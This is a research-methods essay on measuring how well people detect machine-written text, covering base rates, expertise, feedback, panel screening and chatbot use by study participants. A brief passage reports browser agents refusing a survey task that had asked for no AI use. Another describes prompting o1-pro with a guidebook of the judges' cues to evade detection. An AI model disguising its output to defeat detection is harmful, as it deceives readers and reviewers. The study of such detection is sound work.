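Suppose a judge has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 2% of essays at a school are machine-written. Of 10,000 essays, 200 are machine-written, and the judge flags 180 of them. The judge also flags 490 of the 9,800 human-written essays. Only 180 of the 670 flagged essays are machine-written, a positive predictive value of about 27%.

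| Machine-written share | Texts called "machine" that are machine-written | Texts called "human" that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 67% | 1% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% |
| 80% | 99% | 30% |

The same judge would be right 92.5% of the time on a test where half the texts are machine-generated, even though most of the judge's accusations at the school would be false. Where machine text is common, accusations are usually correct, but the judge's "human" verdicts are much less reliable.

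When machine text is rare, the false-alarm rate affects the predictive value far more than the hit rate does. If the judge at the school caught every machine essay, the predictive value would rise only from 27% to 29%. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1% instead, the predictive value would rise to 65%. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects generated images and video, and calls accuracy on a balanced test "a poor deployment guide". It recommends using such detectors to decide what deserves closer review.

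Nobody is likely to know the exact share of machine-written essays at a school, so a study should give predictive values for a range of plausible shares.

### If the cut-off moves

The calculation assumes that the judge uses the same cut-off at the school as in the test, but the experiments with fingerprints and faces give reason to doubt this. The judge with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a d' of about 2.9 and a c of about 0.2. If these rates come from an even test and d' stays the same, several things could happen when the share of machine texts falls to 2%.

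| Change in the judge's cut-off | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.3 | 94% | 9% | 18% |
| Stays put | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| Rises by 0.66, the size of the shift in the 2022 fingerprint study | 73% | 1.1% | 59% |
| Rises by 1.33, the full shift under the formula | 48% | 0.15% | 87% |

The figure in the first row is arbitrary and illustrates what would happen if judges became more suspicious as machine texts became rarer. The third row may understate the shift, because the fingerprint study went only from 50% to 90%, a smaller change than from 50% to 2%. Still, the table shows that a predictive value of 27% could be far too low or somewhat too high, even if the test measured the judge's ability perfectly.

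The most likely outcome depends on which of their mistakes judges learn about at work. Growns and Kukucka's participants kept roughly the same error rates when they got no feedback, and a teacher who never finds out who wrote the essays may do the same. But feedback at work can be one-sided. Weatherford and colleagues point out that someone who checks IDs often learns that they wrongly rejected a real ID, because its owner can produce other documents, but may never learn that they accepted a fake. Similarly, a teacher may learn that an accusation was false when the student produces earlier drafts, but never learn about the generated essays that passed. This would probably make the teacher more cautious about accusing students, with fewer false alarms and more misses than in the test.

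An experimenter who wants figures for a particular school should therefore follow the even test with a second one at a realistic share. Judges in the second test should get only the information and feedback they would have at work. At a share of 2%, only about 20 of 1,000 judgments would be of machine texts, too few to measure the hit rate precisely. The other 980 would give a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, which has the greater effect on the predictive value.

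## Which experience and training make a better judge

Researchers call people expert judges of machine text for different reasons. A surgeon knows the subject of a surgical paper, a teacher has read thousands of student essays, and a heavy chatbot user knows how chatbots write. Some people are also good at solving unfamiliar problems of any kind. A person may have one of these advantages without the others, and the evidence that they help is much better for some than for others.

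### Knowledge of the subject

*Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* (Doru, 2025) compared 22 medical specialists with 13 humanities scholars. Each read two pairs of German term papers on medical topics. In each pair, a medical student had written one paper before ChatGPT came into general use, and ChatGPT 3.5 had written the other from the same title and outline. The specialists identified the machine paper in 31 of 43 decisions (72%) and the humanities scholars in 17 of 26 (65%). Across both groups, people were right 68% of the time on the topics they knew better and 72% on the others. Only 3 of the 187 reasons they gave concerned content errors.

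Sixty-nine decisions are too few to rule out a real advantage for the specialists, and the two groups mostly read different papers. But in a larger study by Waltzer and colleagues, which Doru cites, 140 college instructors picked the generated essay out of a pair 70% of the time, and knowing the topic made no significant difference. In the review by Ramos, 20 oral surgeons who read full-length manuscripts from their own field were right only 54% of the time.

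Some contrary evidence comes from *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Chein, Martinez and Barone, 2024), which tested members of the public on short online texts (about 50 words each, according to Temple University, 2025). Participants' d' was 0.54 on general-interest texts and 0.21 on science texts. People may notice odd writing more easily in the genres they usually read, but the science texts could also have been harder for everyone. Only testing scientists on the same texts could show which explanation is right.

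### Skill in writing and teaching

Fiedler and Döpke (2025), whose study Ramos reviewed, gave 63 university lecturers excerpts resembling German theses. The lecturers recognized 57% of the machine texts and 64% of the human ones. Their false-alarm rate was therefore 36%, and their d' was about 0.5.

An earlier study, *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024), compared novice and experienced teachers. As Milička and colleagues summarize it, the novices couldn't tell generated essays from students' essays. The experienced teachers did slightly better on good essays but failed on weak ones, possibly because they didn't realize that a model can write badly on request. Both groups were overconfident.

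People who work with language for a living haven't done much better. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, cite a 2023 study by Casal and Kessler in which applied linguists could not reliably tell who or what had written the abstracts of four studies. Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, gave 69 translators three Italian short stories, two of them by ChatGPT. The average result was inconclusive, but 16.2% of the translators separated the machine stories from the human one. They may well have a skill that the others lack, but three stories are too few to establish it for any one person, because someone who tossed a coin for each story would get all three right one time in eight.

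### Familiarity with machine text

The largest gaps between groups of judges appear when researchers compare frequent users of language models with people who rarely use them, as Russell and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues describe a similar result from 2023, when Guo and colleagues had eight frequent users and nine people with little or no experience judge answers by people and by GPT-3.5. The frequent users were right at least 90% of the time, while the others were right 48% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese.

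Other studies found no such advantage. Milička and colleagues asked 254 Czech speakers how often they used language models, on an eight-point scale from never to every day, and the answers did not predict accuracy. Doru's participants with at least a little ChatGPT experience were right 74% of the time and the rest 67%, a difference well within chance. (Only seven of the 35 claimed more than a little, since this was mid-2023.)

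The disagreement may arise because asking people about their chatbot use doesn't measure how much machine prose they have read. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to fix spreadsheets reads little of its prose, while someone who drafts articles with it reads a lot and always knows which sentences it wrote. Social media users also see a lot of machine text, but they aren't told which posts are machine-generated. In the study by Chein and colleagues, heavier phone and social media users were more likely to mistake machine text for human writing. If this explanation is right, the ability to tell them apart depends on how much machine prose a person has read while knowing its source, which no study has measured directly.

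### General reasoning ability

Chein and colleagues also gave their participants a short visual pattern-completion test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. Those who scored higher were better at telling the texts apart. A person who scored one standard deviation above the mean had a d' about 0.17 higher than an average scorer, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3. The researchers call this association strong, but it looks moderate. Empathy made no difference to how well participants told the texts apart.

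Effort may explain part of the association. A participant who hurries through the puzzles for the money will probably hurry through the texts too, and score badly on both. Participants who did better on a simple attention task were also better at picking out human social media comments, which fits this explanation.

### Why one study found 88% and another 59%

The two broadest recent studies seem to disagree sharply. Wang and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 87.6% across 16 datasets in nine languages. Their 19 judges were specialists, from final-year undergraduates to postdocs, and all were native speakers. Kalashnikova and colleagues found 59% accuracy among 214 people who labeled 500 texts, half of them machine-written, and who leaned slightly toward answering "human".

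Experience with models is the obvious explanation, but the tasks also differed. Most of Wang and colleagues' judges compared pairs, which is easier, and only two of the datasets used single texts. One judge correctly classified 50.1% of 900 Arabic tweets, and another judge correctly classified 80.0% of 300 Russian academic summaries. Their combined accuracy was 58%, almost the same as that of Kalashnikova and colleagues' participants. The match is partly luck, because tweets make up three-quarters of the 1,200 texts and are unusually hard. Still, little of the 87.6% comes from the single-text task that Kalashnikova and colleagues used.

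The machine texts were also easy to recognize in some datasets, because Wang and colleagues had used fairly plain prompts and left in bullet points and formatting symbols. The researchers later asked the judges to write prompts that would hide the differences the judges had noticed. The same judges averaged 72.5% accuracy on 13 datasets with new machine texts.

The formulas for pairs and single texts give a rough idea of how much these differences matter.

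| | Correct on pairs | Correct on single texts |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, original prompts | 87.6% (measured) | 79% (estimated) |
| Wang and colleagues, improved prompts | 72.5% (measured) | 66% (estimated) |
| Kalashnikova and colleagues | 63% (estimated) | 59% (measured) |

The format appears to account for about 9 points of the 29-point gap between the studies, and the prompts for up to another 13. These estimates could be off by several points, because they treat all of Wang and colleagues' tasks as pairs and all judges as equally able. The comparison with the improved prompts may also be unfair to the experts, because those prompts targeted the cues that these judges relied on. Even so, the gap that expertise could explain is much smaller than 29 points.

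Experts also did poorly on some material. A judge who saw pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia articles was right 50.7% of the time, and Wang and colleagues suspect that models imitate Wikipedia well because they trained on so much of it. Among tweets in the Levantine dialect, the judge of Arabic tweets called 31% of the human ones machine-written, but only 15% of GPT-4o's. Experts who judged the same texts, however, hardly differed. Five people who compared Chinese answers from a question-and-answer site scored 99% or 100%.

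Many of the datasets had a single judge, so nobody can tell how much of a low score is due to the judge and how much to the texts. A better comparison would give experts and ordinary readers the same texts in the same format.

### What judges look for

Familiarity could help because inexperienced judges rely on misleading cues. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* shows this for online profiles. The researchers measured which features of a profile made people suspect a machine and which were actually more common in machine-generated profiles.

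| Feature of the profile | Change in the odds that people suspected a machine | Change in the odds that a machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +11% | +23% |
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Conversational words | −5% | −10% |
| Grammar mistakes | +5% | −15% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |

People interpreted the first three features correctly, though they gave repetition far too little weight, and they took the last three as signs of the wrong source. They also took mentions of family and use of the first person as signs of a human writer, although these were just as common in machine-written profiles. Overall, they were right 51.7% of the time. Classifying a profile as machine-written if at least one in three other readers had found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time.

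Wrong beliefs about what marks human writing can make people judge worse than chance. A further experiment used software to select machine-generated profiles with the features that people associate with human writers. Participants took these for human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles by real people, which gives a d' of about −0.4.

The Czech participants had a different misconception. They tended to assume that the text that was easier to read was the human one, but they found the machine text easier in about 70% of pairs. Without feedback, they also expected machine text to be formal and cohesive. Kalashnikova and colleagues' participants associated machine text with a *lack* of cohesion, so untrained readers apparently disagree about whether some cues suggest a human or a machine.

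Wang and colleagues' judges relied on more specific signs. Human texts contained exact names, dates, places and links, while machine texts were general. Machine texts also lacked regional and religious nuances, were similar in length and structure, and were mostly neutral or cheerful. Some contained stray formatting symbols or words from another language. A few of these signs may come from how the researchers collected the texts, since copying a web page can strip out its formatting. Better prompts removed some signs, but the models still had trouble with cultural detail and varied structure.

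Doru's expert participants often cited repetition, redundancy and the lack of a common thread as reasons for thinking a machine had written a paper. Doru counted reasons for wrong choices along with reasons for right ones, so the counts don't show whether noticing these features helped. Many who chose wrongly said afterward that they had underestimated the student or overestimated ChatGPT, so a judge needs a realistic idea of both human and machine writing.

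### Whether the skill carries over to new models

Russell and colleagues' panel of heavy users recognized articles written by several models. *Beyond Detection* (2026) reports that one of these was o1-pro, which was newly released at the time. The result is encouraging, but the panel had only five people.

Newer models can be further from human writing than older ones in some respects. Kendro and colleagues compared essays by 240 people with 120 essays by four versions of ChatGPT, all on the same exam question. All four versions used a more varied vocabulary than the people, and the two newest, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed from them most. A program could use that difference to detect machine-generated text, but readers may not notice it.

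A cue can also reverse from one model version to the next. Kendro and colleagues describe a study by Wen and Laporte in which GPT-3.5 used a less varied vocabulary than human storytellers and GPT-4 a more varied one. Someone who had learned from GPT-3.5 that machines repeat their words would have misjudged GPT-4. Both of these studies cover models only up to early 2025, so they can't show whether today's heavy users would recognize today's models. An experimenter can test this by including texts from a model the judges have never used and calculating d' for those texts separately.

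### Learning from feedback

The strongest evidence that people can learn to detect machine text comes from Milička and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each of 672 Czech texts of many kinds and asked it to continue in the same style. They then paired about 100 words of each machine continuation with about 100 words of the real one. Each participant saw 17 random pairs, said which text was easier to read and which was human, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers told a random half of the participants the right answer after every pair.

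| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55.4% | 65.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 52.0–58.7% | 62.4–67.8% |
| d', converted from pairs | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Mean confidence (1–7) | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The feedback group's average of 65.1% correct understates what they learned, because it includes the early pairs, when they had learned little. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each pair. That implies a rise from roughly 55% correct at the start to 74% at the end, although the actual results varied a good deal. The group without feedback did not improve.

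Feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The most confident answers were the most accurate in the group that got feedback, but were right less than half the time in the group that didn't. Average confidence was nearly the same in both groups. Several participants without feedback were repeatedly wrong, apparently because they kept following a bad rule, and nobody in the feedback group did that.

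The experiment does not show how long the skill lasts or how far it extends. All the machine texts came from one model and one prompt, and the researchers did not test the participants again later or on texts from another model. Some of what people learned may have been specific to GPT-4o's Czech.

### Why feedback failed in another experiment

Feedback made no difference in the 2022 profile experiments. Half of about 1,000 participants learned after each of 12 professional profiles whether they had judged it correctly, and they were right 51.2% of the time. Their roughly 6,000 judgments would have been enough to reveal a gain like the one in the Czech study. Offering a bonus in a separate experiment didn't help either.

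The Czech participants judged pairs, while the others judged single profiles, but this doesn't explain the null result by arithmetic alone. The Czech gain in d' would correspond to a rise from about 54% to 61% on single texts, which the profile experiment would easily have detected. Text length is not a convincing explanation either, since the profiles had 60 to 90 words and the Czech texts about 100. (Length can matter for very short texts. Chein and colleagues found that people recognized machine texts more often when they were longer, by about four percentage points for every ten words.)

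Pairs may still make feedback more useful. A reader who learns that a single profile came from a machine has to guess which of its features indicated that. With a pair on the same topic, the reader can see how the two differ.

The machine texts differed too. The profile researchers had trained GPT-3 further on thousands of real profiles, so it had learned the style of the people it was imitating, while GPT-4o had only an instruction and the opening of a text. Nonsense and repetition were still usable cues in the profiles, but weak ones. Participants also spent a median of only 14 seconds on each profile. The Czech feedback group took a consistent lead only in the second half of its session, around the point where the profile experiment was nearly over.

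These explanations imply different results, so one experiment could test several of them. Participants would all judge the same texts, but would be randomly assigned to see them singly or in pairs, with or without feedback. If feedback helped only those who saw pairs, that would mean people learn from comparing the texts.

### Practice and instructions

Practice without feedback seems to do little. Kalashnikova and colleagues found an effect of 0.1–0.2%, which they call practically negligible, even though their participants judged about 37 texts each on average. Loth and colleagues saw accuracy rise over the first 15 to 20 news fragments and fall after about 30, which they attribute to learning and fatigue. But nearly all of their fragments were machine-written, so people would also have become more accurate just by answering "machine" more often. Participants also averaged only about two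 judgments each, so the later part of the curve must come from a small minority of them.

Brief instruction has had mixed results. In 2021, Clark and colleagues tried three kinds of training with GPT-3 texts: written advice, labeled examples, and pairs of texts to compare. Milička and colleagues report that only the examples produced a significant improvement, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that accuracy reached only about 55%.

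*DEDICAITE*, a randomized study of 295 university teachers, tested detailed written instructions on linguistic cues. Each teacher judged one academic text by a student or by ChatGPT. Those with instructions were right 66% of the time and those without 63.8%, not a significant difference. Teachers outside the humanities scored 75% with the instructions and 59% without. Because they gained 16 points while the whole group gained only two, the humanities scholars must have done worse with the instructions. This could happen if, for example, the advice replaced their own good judgment, but a finding that instructions help one subgroup and harm the other needs to be repeated before a university builds a course on it.

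Wang and colleagues say that seeing a few labeled examples first made their judges more accurate. Their figures can't really show this, because the judges who saw examples mostly worked on different datasets from those who didn't. On the one set of Chinese answers that allows a direct comparison, accuracy was already 99.6% without examples.

### What to record about each judge

Job titles are a poor substitute for measuring experience. An experimenter should ask every judge the following questions before the test, so that the texts don't influence the answers:

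- How well do you know this topic? (Repeat this for each topic in the test, since a pediatrician may know little about neurology.)
- How many texts of this kind do you read in a typical month, and do you grade or edit them?
- How often do you use language models to write or revise prose, as opposed to code or quick questions? Which models, and for how long?
- Have you ever practiced telling machine text from human writing and learned the right answers?
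- Is the language of the texts your first language?

A short reasoning test is worth adding to a study of why people differ. It should come with a separate attention check so that the experimenter can tell ability from effort. Confidence ratings after each text take little effort to collect and show whether people know when they are right. The experimenter should also record the order of the texts and the time spent on each.

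Self-reports are only a rough guide to people's familiarity with machine text. The most direct measure is their score on a separate set of texts with known answers, which researchers can also use to check whether the questionnaire predicts performance. A study that compares kinds of expertise needs people who have one kind without another, such as teachers who never use chatbots and heavy chatbot users who have never taught. If all the teachers in a sample are also heavy chatbot users, no analysis can separate the effects of teaching from those of chatbot use.

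### When to give feedback

To measure people's current ability, the experimenter should withhold feedback until the end of the test. Seeing the answers to just 17 pairs changed the Czech participants' ability, so a test with feedback measures both the ability people started with and what they learned during it. Feedback can also shift judges' cut-off when one kind of text is rare. Judges can still see their results afterward, as both Czech groups did.

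In a study of how good people can become, judges should get feedback only during training. They practice on one set of texts with answers, then take the test on new texts without answers. A control group should read the same practice texts without the answers, so that the experimenter can separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. The test should include texts from the model used in the practice set and from at least one other model. If judges improve only on texts from the first model, they have learned to recognize that model rather than machine writing in general. Repeating the test a few weeks later with fresh texts would show whether the skill lasts.

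If a study is about learning, or about a workplace where people find out when they were wrong, it should randomly assign some participants to receive feedback. In a workplace study, the feedback should resemble what people would get on the job, which for teachers may mean hearing only about false accusations. Comparing d' (sensitivity) and c (response bias) between participants with and without feedback would show whether people had learned to tell the texts apart or only to accuse less often.

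## Recruiting and screening judges

The surest way to find judges for a study of typical readers is random sampling, in which the researcher draws names from a list of the whole population, giving each person a known chance of selection. A university can do this with its staff directory. For the general public, researchers usually settle for volunteers from an online platform, who may be younger and more used to computers than other people.

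Researchers often draw conclusions about much broader groups than they sampled. In one study that Ramos reviewed, six recreational athletes and coaches judged training plans, and the researchers concluded that even professional coaches often can't tell a generated plan from an expert's. In another, the researchers drew conclusions about humans in general from 600 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

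To study the best readers, the experimenter should look for likely candidates, screen many of them and retest the top scorers on new texts. A random sample would include too few skilled readers. If one person in 100 has the skill, a random sample of 200 will contain about two of them, and their scores will barely affect the average.

### Five heavy users and 300 articles

Russell and colleagues carried out such a search by hiring native English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing website, and testing them on five rounds of 60 nonfiction articles. The human articles came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. The judges rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. They didn't see the titles, and the researchers never told them which answers were right.

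The first round started with five people of varied backgrounds. Four of them were the inexperienced judges who did hardly better than guessing, yet their average confidence was 4.03. One of the four used language models every day, though not for writing. The fifth person, who edited generated text daily, was almost always right, so the researchers recruited four more people with a similar background. In the first round, these five experts had an average confidence of 4.39, only slightly higher than that of the inexperienced judges. (The paper's summary table gives the experts' false-alarm rate as 4.0%, but their individual rates average 3.3%.)

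GPT-4o wrote the machine articles for the first round, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those for the second. In the third, GPT-4o wrote the articles and then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. The fourth round used o1-pro, a reasoning model released during the study. For the fifth, the experts listed the clues they looked for, and the researchers turned the lists into a guidebook and told o1-pro to avoid everything in it. Each cell below gives the hit rate and then the false-alarm rate, in percent.

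| | GPT-4o | Claude | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 97 / 3 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 7 | 90 / 23 |
| Judge 2 | 97 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 87 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 87 / 10 |
| Judge 3 | 87 / 7 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 0 / 3 |
| Judge 4 | 90 / 7 | 97 / 13 | 100 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Judge 5 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 7 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 |
| Majority | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

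The majority of judges was wrong about only one article, in the fourth round, but individual judges were less reliable. Judge 2, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on words that models overuse as a clue, mistook 30% of the human articles in the second round for machine-written ones.

Judge 3 made only two mistakes across the second and third rounds, then missed 25 of o1-pro's 30 articles in the fourth and all 30 in the fifth. The judge took contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used them often. With the log-linear correction, Judge 3's d' fell from about 2.5 in the first round to 1.2 in the fourth and −0.5 in the fifth. An experimenter should therefore retest a panel before using it on texts from a new model.

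### Choosing judges by their scores

According to an appendix to the paper, the researchers looked for additional experts by recruiting ten people who used language models frequently, had edited generated text and had worked as editors or writers. Each recruit first judged five articles from the first round that at most two of the original five judges had got right. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to judge the rest of that round's 60 articles. Four of those five reached the pass mark of 54 out of 60 and became the additional experts.

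The paper's title describes frequent users of ChatGPT for writing as accurate detectors, but six of these ten users didn't qualify. Some of the six may have been good judges, because a screen of five difficult articles is often wrong. Someone who tosses a coin passes by getting at least four of the five right 19% of the time (6 of the 32 equally likely outcomes), while someone who is right about 80% of such articles fails 26% of the time. A longer screen can reduce both kinds of error.

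| True accuracy on the screening texts | Chance of at least 4 out of 5 | Chance of at least 15 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 2% |
| 80% | 74% | 80% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% |

About half of the screening texts should be human, or someone who always answers "machine" could pass.

Almost nobody scores 54 out of 60 by guessing, but a fairly good judge can still pass by luck. A judge with a true accuracy of 85% has about an 18% chance of passing. Such judges score about 91% on average when they pass, but would average 85% on new articles. The experts' first-round scores are inflated in the same way, because those scores decided who counted as an expert. Judge 3 qualified with 54, the minimum score.

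The other four rounds are a fair check because the researchers had already chosen the panel. The five experts were right 94.7% of the time in the first round and 93.7% in the second and third, so the first-round score was probably inflated only slightly. The average fell to 85.7% in the last two rounds, but the four judges other than Judge 3 were still right about 94% of the time.

Experimenters should therefore screen judges on one set of texts and score them on another. They should fix the pass mark before screening begins, and report how many people took the screening test and how many passed.

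Untrained readers should also judge the second set, to show whether its texts are easy to classify. Russell and colleagues tested their four inexperienced judges only in the first round, so their results don't show how ordinary readers would have done on the articles by Claude or o1-pro. The experimenter should give untrained readers the same texts, pay and instructions as the experts, but should not select them by how well they detect machine text.

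### Majority votes

A panel can be much more accurate than its members. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

0.8⁵ + (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) + (10 × 0.8³ × 0.2²) = 0.94

The terms are the chances that exactly five, four and three judges are right.

Shared mistakes remove most of this gain. Suppose 15% of the texts contain a cue that misleads all five judges, and each judge is right about 94% of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 85% of the time. If all five follow the same rule on every text, the panel is no more accurate than one judge.

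Majority voting lowers accuracy when judges are usually wrong. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were right only 27% of the time when they faced GPT-4.5 with its persona. If five independent judges were each right that often, their majority would be right only 13% of the time.

The experts in Russell and colleagues' study seem to have made errors almost independently. If their errors were independent, we would expect one or two wrong majorities in 300 articles, given each judge's error rates in each round, and there was one. The experts also looked for different things. Judge 1 noticed the names that models reused for people in their articles (about two-thirds of those by GPT-4o and Claude included an Emily or a Sarah), while Judge 4 concentrated on the article's flow and Judge 5 on whether quotations sounded natural. The one wrong majority came from a shared habit. The three judges who paid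 most attention to vocabulary and sentence structure found too few clues in either.

Over all five rounds, individual experts correctly classified 79% to 96% of the articles, averaging 91%, well below the near-perfect score of their majority vote. A school where one teacher reads each essay should base its expectations on the individual figures. A study that compares an expert panel with single untrained readers exaggerates the value of expertise, because part of the difference comes from voting. A fair study would compare the panel with the majority vote of five untrained readers.

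### Volunteers who differ from their profession

If a claim is about a profession, such as teaching, the members who volunteer as judges may differ from the rest. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, report that every forensic black-box study they know of relied on volunteers. According to *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021), the organizers of the large American bullet study sought volunteers through a professional association, at meetings and on email lists, and 173 examiners returned results. The organizers accepted only association members who worked in accredited public laboratories in the United States or its territories.

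Khan and Carriquiry examined the résumés of 60 expert witnesses on firearms to see whom these rules left out. The 60 are not a random sample either, because the database they came from leans toward federal courts. But only 38.3% were both current members of the association and public employees, so the rules would have excluded most of them. The excluded examiners may well make more errors, since accredited laboratories have to test their staff's competence.

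Teachers who answer an email headed "Can you spot ChatGPT?" may be unusually interested in the topic or unusually confident. The organizer can instead draw names at random from the staff list and invite each person individually. Some will decline, but the organizer can count them and compare them with the participants by subject taught and years of service.

### Missing answers

Participants also drop out or skip items. In a study of palm prints by Eldridge and colleagues, 328 examiners enrolled and 226 returned at least one answer. Those 226 had 4,972 comparisons of prints from different palms to complete, and reached a conclusion, counting "inconclusive" as one, in 2,560. Twelve of the conclusions were false matches, and the researchers reported an error rate of 0.4%.

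That rate is a good estimate only if the missing answers would have been about as accurate as the others. The original study had found lower accuracy among examiners from unaccredited laboratories, who were also more likely to leave over half of their items blank. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, reanalyzed the data with a model in which people may be more likely to skip items they would get wrong. The estimated error rate rose to 8.4%, and to 28.4% when they also treated inconclusive answers as missing.

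These estimates depend on why the answers are missing, which can't be determined from the data. In the fitted model, examiners hardly ever answered an item that they would have got wrong. The 8.4% estimate is right only if about 17% of the missing comparisons would have ended in a false match. The 28.4% estimate requires about 44%, which is close to chance and hard to believe of people who made 12 such errors in 1,785 definite decisions. The true rate is probably well below 28%, but it could be far above 0.4%.

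An experimenter can show the uncertainty from missing answers without a statistical model. Suppose 100 judges each receive 30 human texts, but a fifth of the 3,000 answers are missing. If 5% of the 2,400 answers received are false alarms, the false-alarm rate for all 3,000 lies between 4% (if every missing answer would have been right) and 24% (if every one would have been wrong). If only 2% of the answers are missing and the rate among the rest is still 5%, the range narrows to 4.9%–6.9%.

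Preventing missing answers is better than correcting for them. Russell and colleagues gave judges a week for each round, or longer if necessary, and let them save their work and come back. Khan and Carriquiry want researchers to publish every item they assigned, including the unanswered ones, and to link each answer to its judge and item.

In *A method for quantifying individual decision thresholds of latent print examiners*, Luby (2023) adds "inconclusive" to item response models as a separate kind of decision. Such models can adjust for some judges seeing harder texts than others, but they can't show how judges would have answered on the texts they skipped.

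### Judges who ask a chatbot

An online judge can paste a text into a chatbot and copy its verdict, in which case the experiment measures the chatbot's ability instead of the judge's. In Russell and colleagues' study, copying would have helped little with the hardest articles, the disguised ones from o1-pro, because GPT-4o caught only 6.7% of them when simply asked to classify them. Current models are far better. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and an instruction, with no web access or examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97% of the fully machine-written texts and misjudged one of 9,687 human texts.

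Even a few judges who cheat can make a study's results misleading. If 90% of judges guess and 10% copy answers from a chatbot that is right 98% of the time, the average accuracy is 54.8%, and a large study would seem to show that people beat chance. Cheating is a bigger problem in a search for exceptional judges, because selecting the top scorers also selects the cheats. Finalists should therefore take their last test under supervision, without phones or chatbots.

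Nobody has a reliable figure for how many online participants use chatbots. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports clear signs of language model use in up to 45% of submissions to the team's own studies.

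Suspected chatbot use among participants differs greatly between recruitment platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran a short survey about drones and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. They flagged people who admitted using a language model, who pasted something for every open question, or who both copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words of outside text. These are suspected cases, since nobody knew for certain who had used a chatbot. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so their answers may not have been independent.

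Programs that complete surveys on their own seem to be rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Suspected agents made up 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and no more than 1% elsewhere, and most behaved more like scripted bots than AI agents. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform had an effect several times larger than that of suspected agents. However, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, which outside researchers can't examine.

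### Discouraging and detecting chatbot use

The simplest precaution is to ask judges not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, they flagged none of 50 participants for suspected AI use, compared with 8% without the request. The difference could be due to chance, and zero in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* cites an experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues in which up to 24% of workers used language models despite such a request.

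Asking participants not to use AI may also stop some AI agents from completing a survey. Xu and Malkin told three browser agents to complete the version of the survey that made this request. Claude and Gemini each refused in all 30 attempts, and Perplexity's agent completed it in 7 of 30.

Blocking copy and paste worked less well. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using a language model, and 29.4% gave worthless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, left pasting enabled in their experiment because they feared a ban might give people the idea of cheating.

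Most of these methods check for pasted answers, but judges in a detection test mainly click "human" or "machine". Experimenters should instead record when a judge copies text from the page, though a judge can avoid this check by photographing the screen. Written explanations provide more evidence, but excluding judges because their explanations sound machine-written would be circular, since the study tests whether people can recognize machine-written text.

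Fast completion is also a doubtful sign of chatbot use. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed chatbot use, 28 gave unusually fast completion as a reason for suspicion. In Xu and Malkin's study, however, the participants suspected of it tended to be slower than the others, taking a median of about ten minutes compared with six.

It also costs little to ask judges at the end whether they used AI, and to promise that the answer won't affect their pay. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8% of Xu and Malkin's participants said they had. Almog and colleagues tried paying for honesty, with a $1 bonus if a participant's answer matched the verdict of detection software on their writing. But this rewards agreement with the software, so an honest person who expects a false alarm would do better to confess. (A bonus for correct judgments has its own drawback, because it gives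 judges a reason to cheat.)

### Exclusion rules

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers, 44 of whom had noticed chatbot use. Of these, 25 excluded the affected answers, 12 kept them with a label, and six kept them without special treatment. Respondents could name more than one approach. An experimenter who chooses among such options after seeing the scores can change the result without meaning to.

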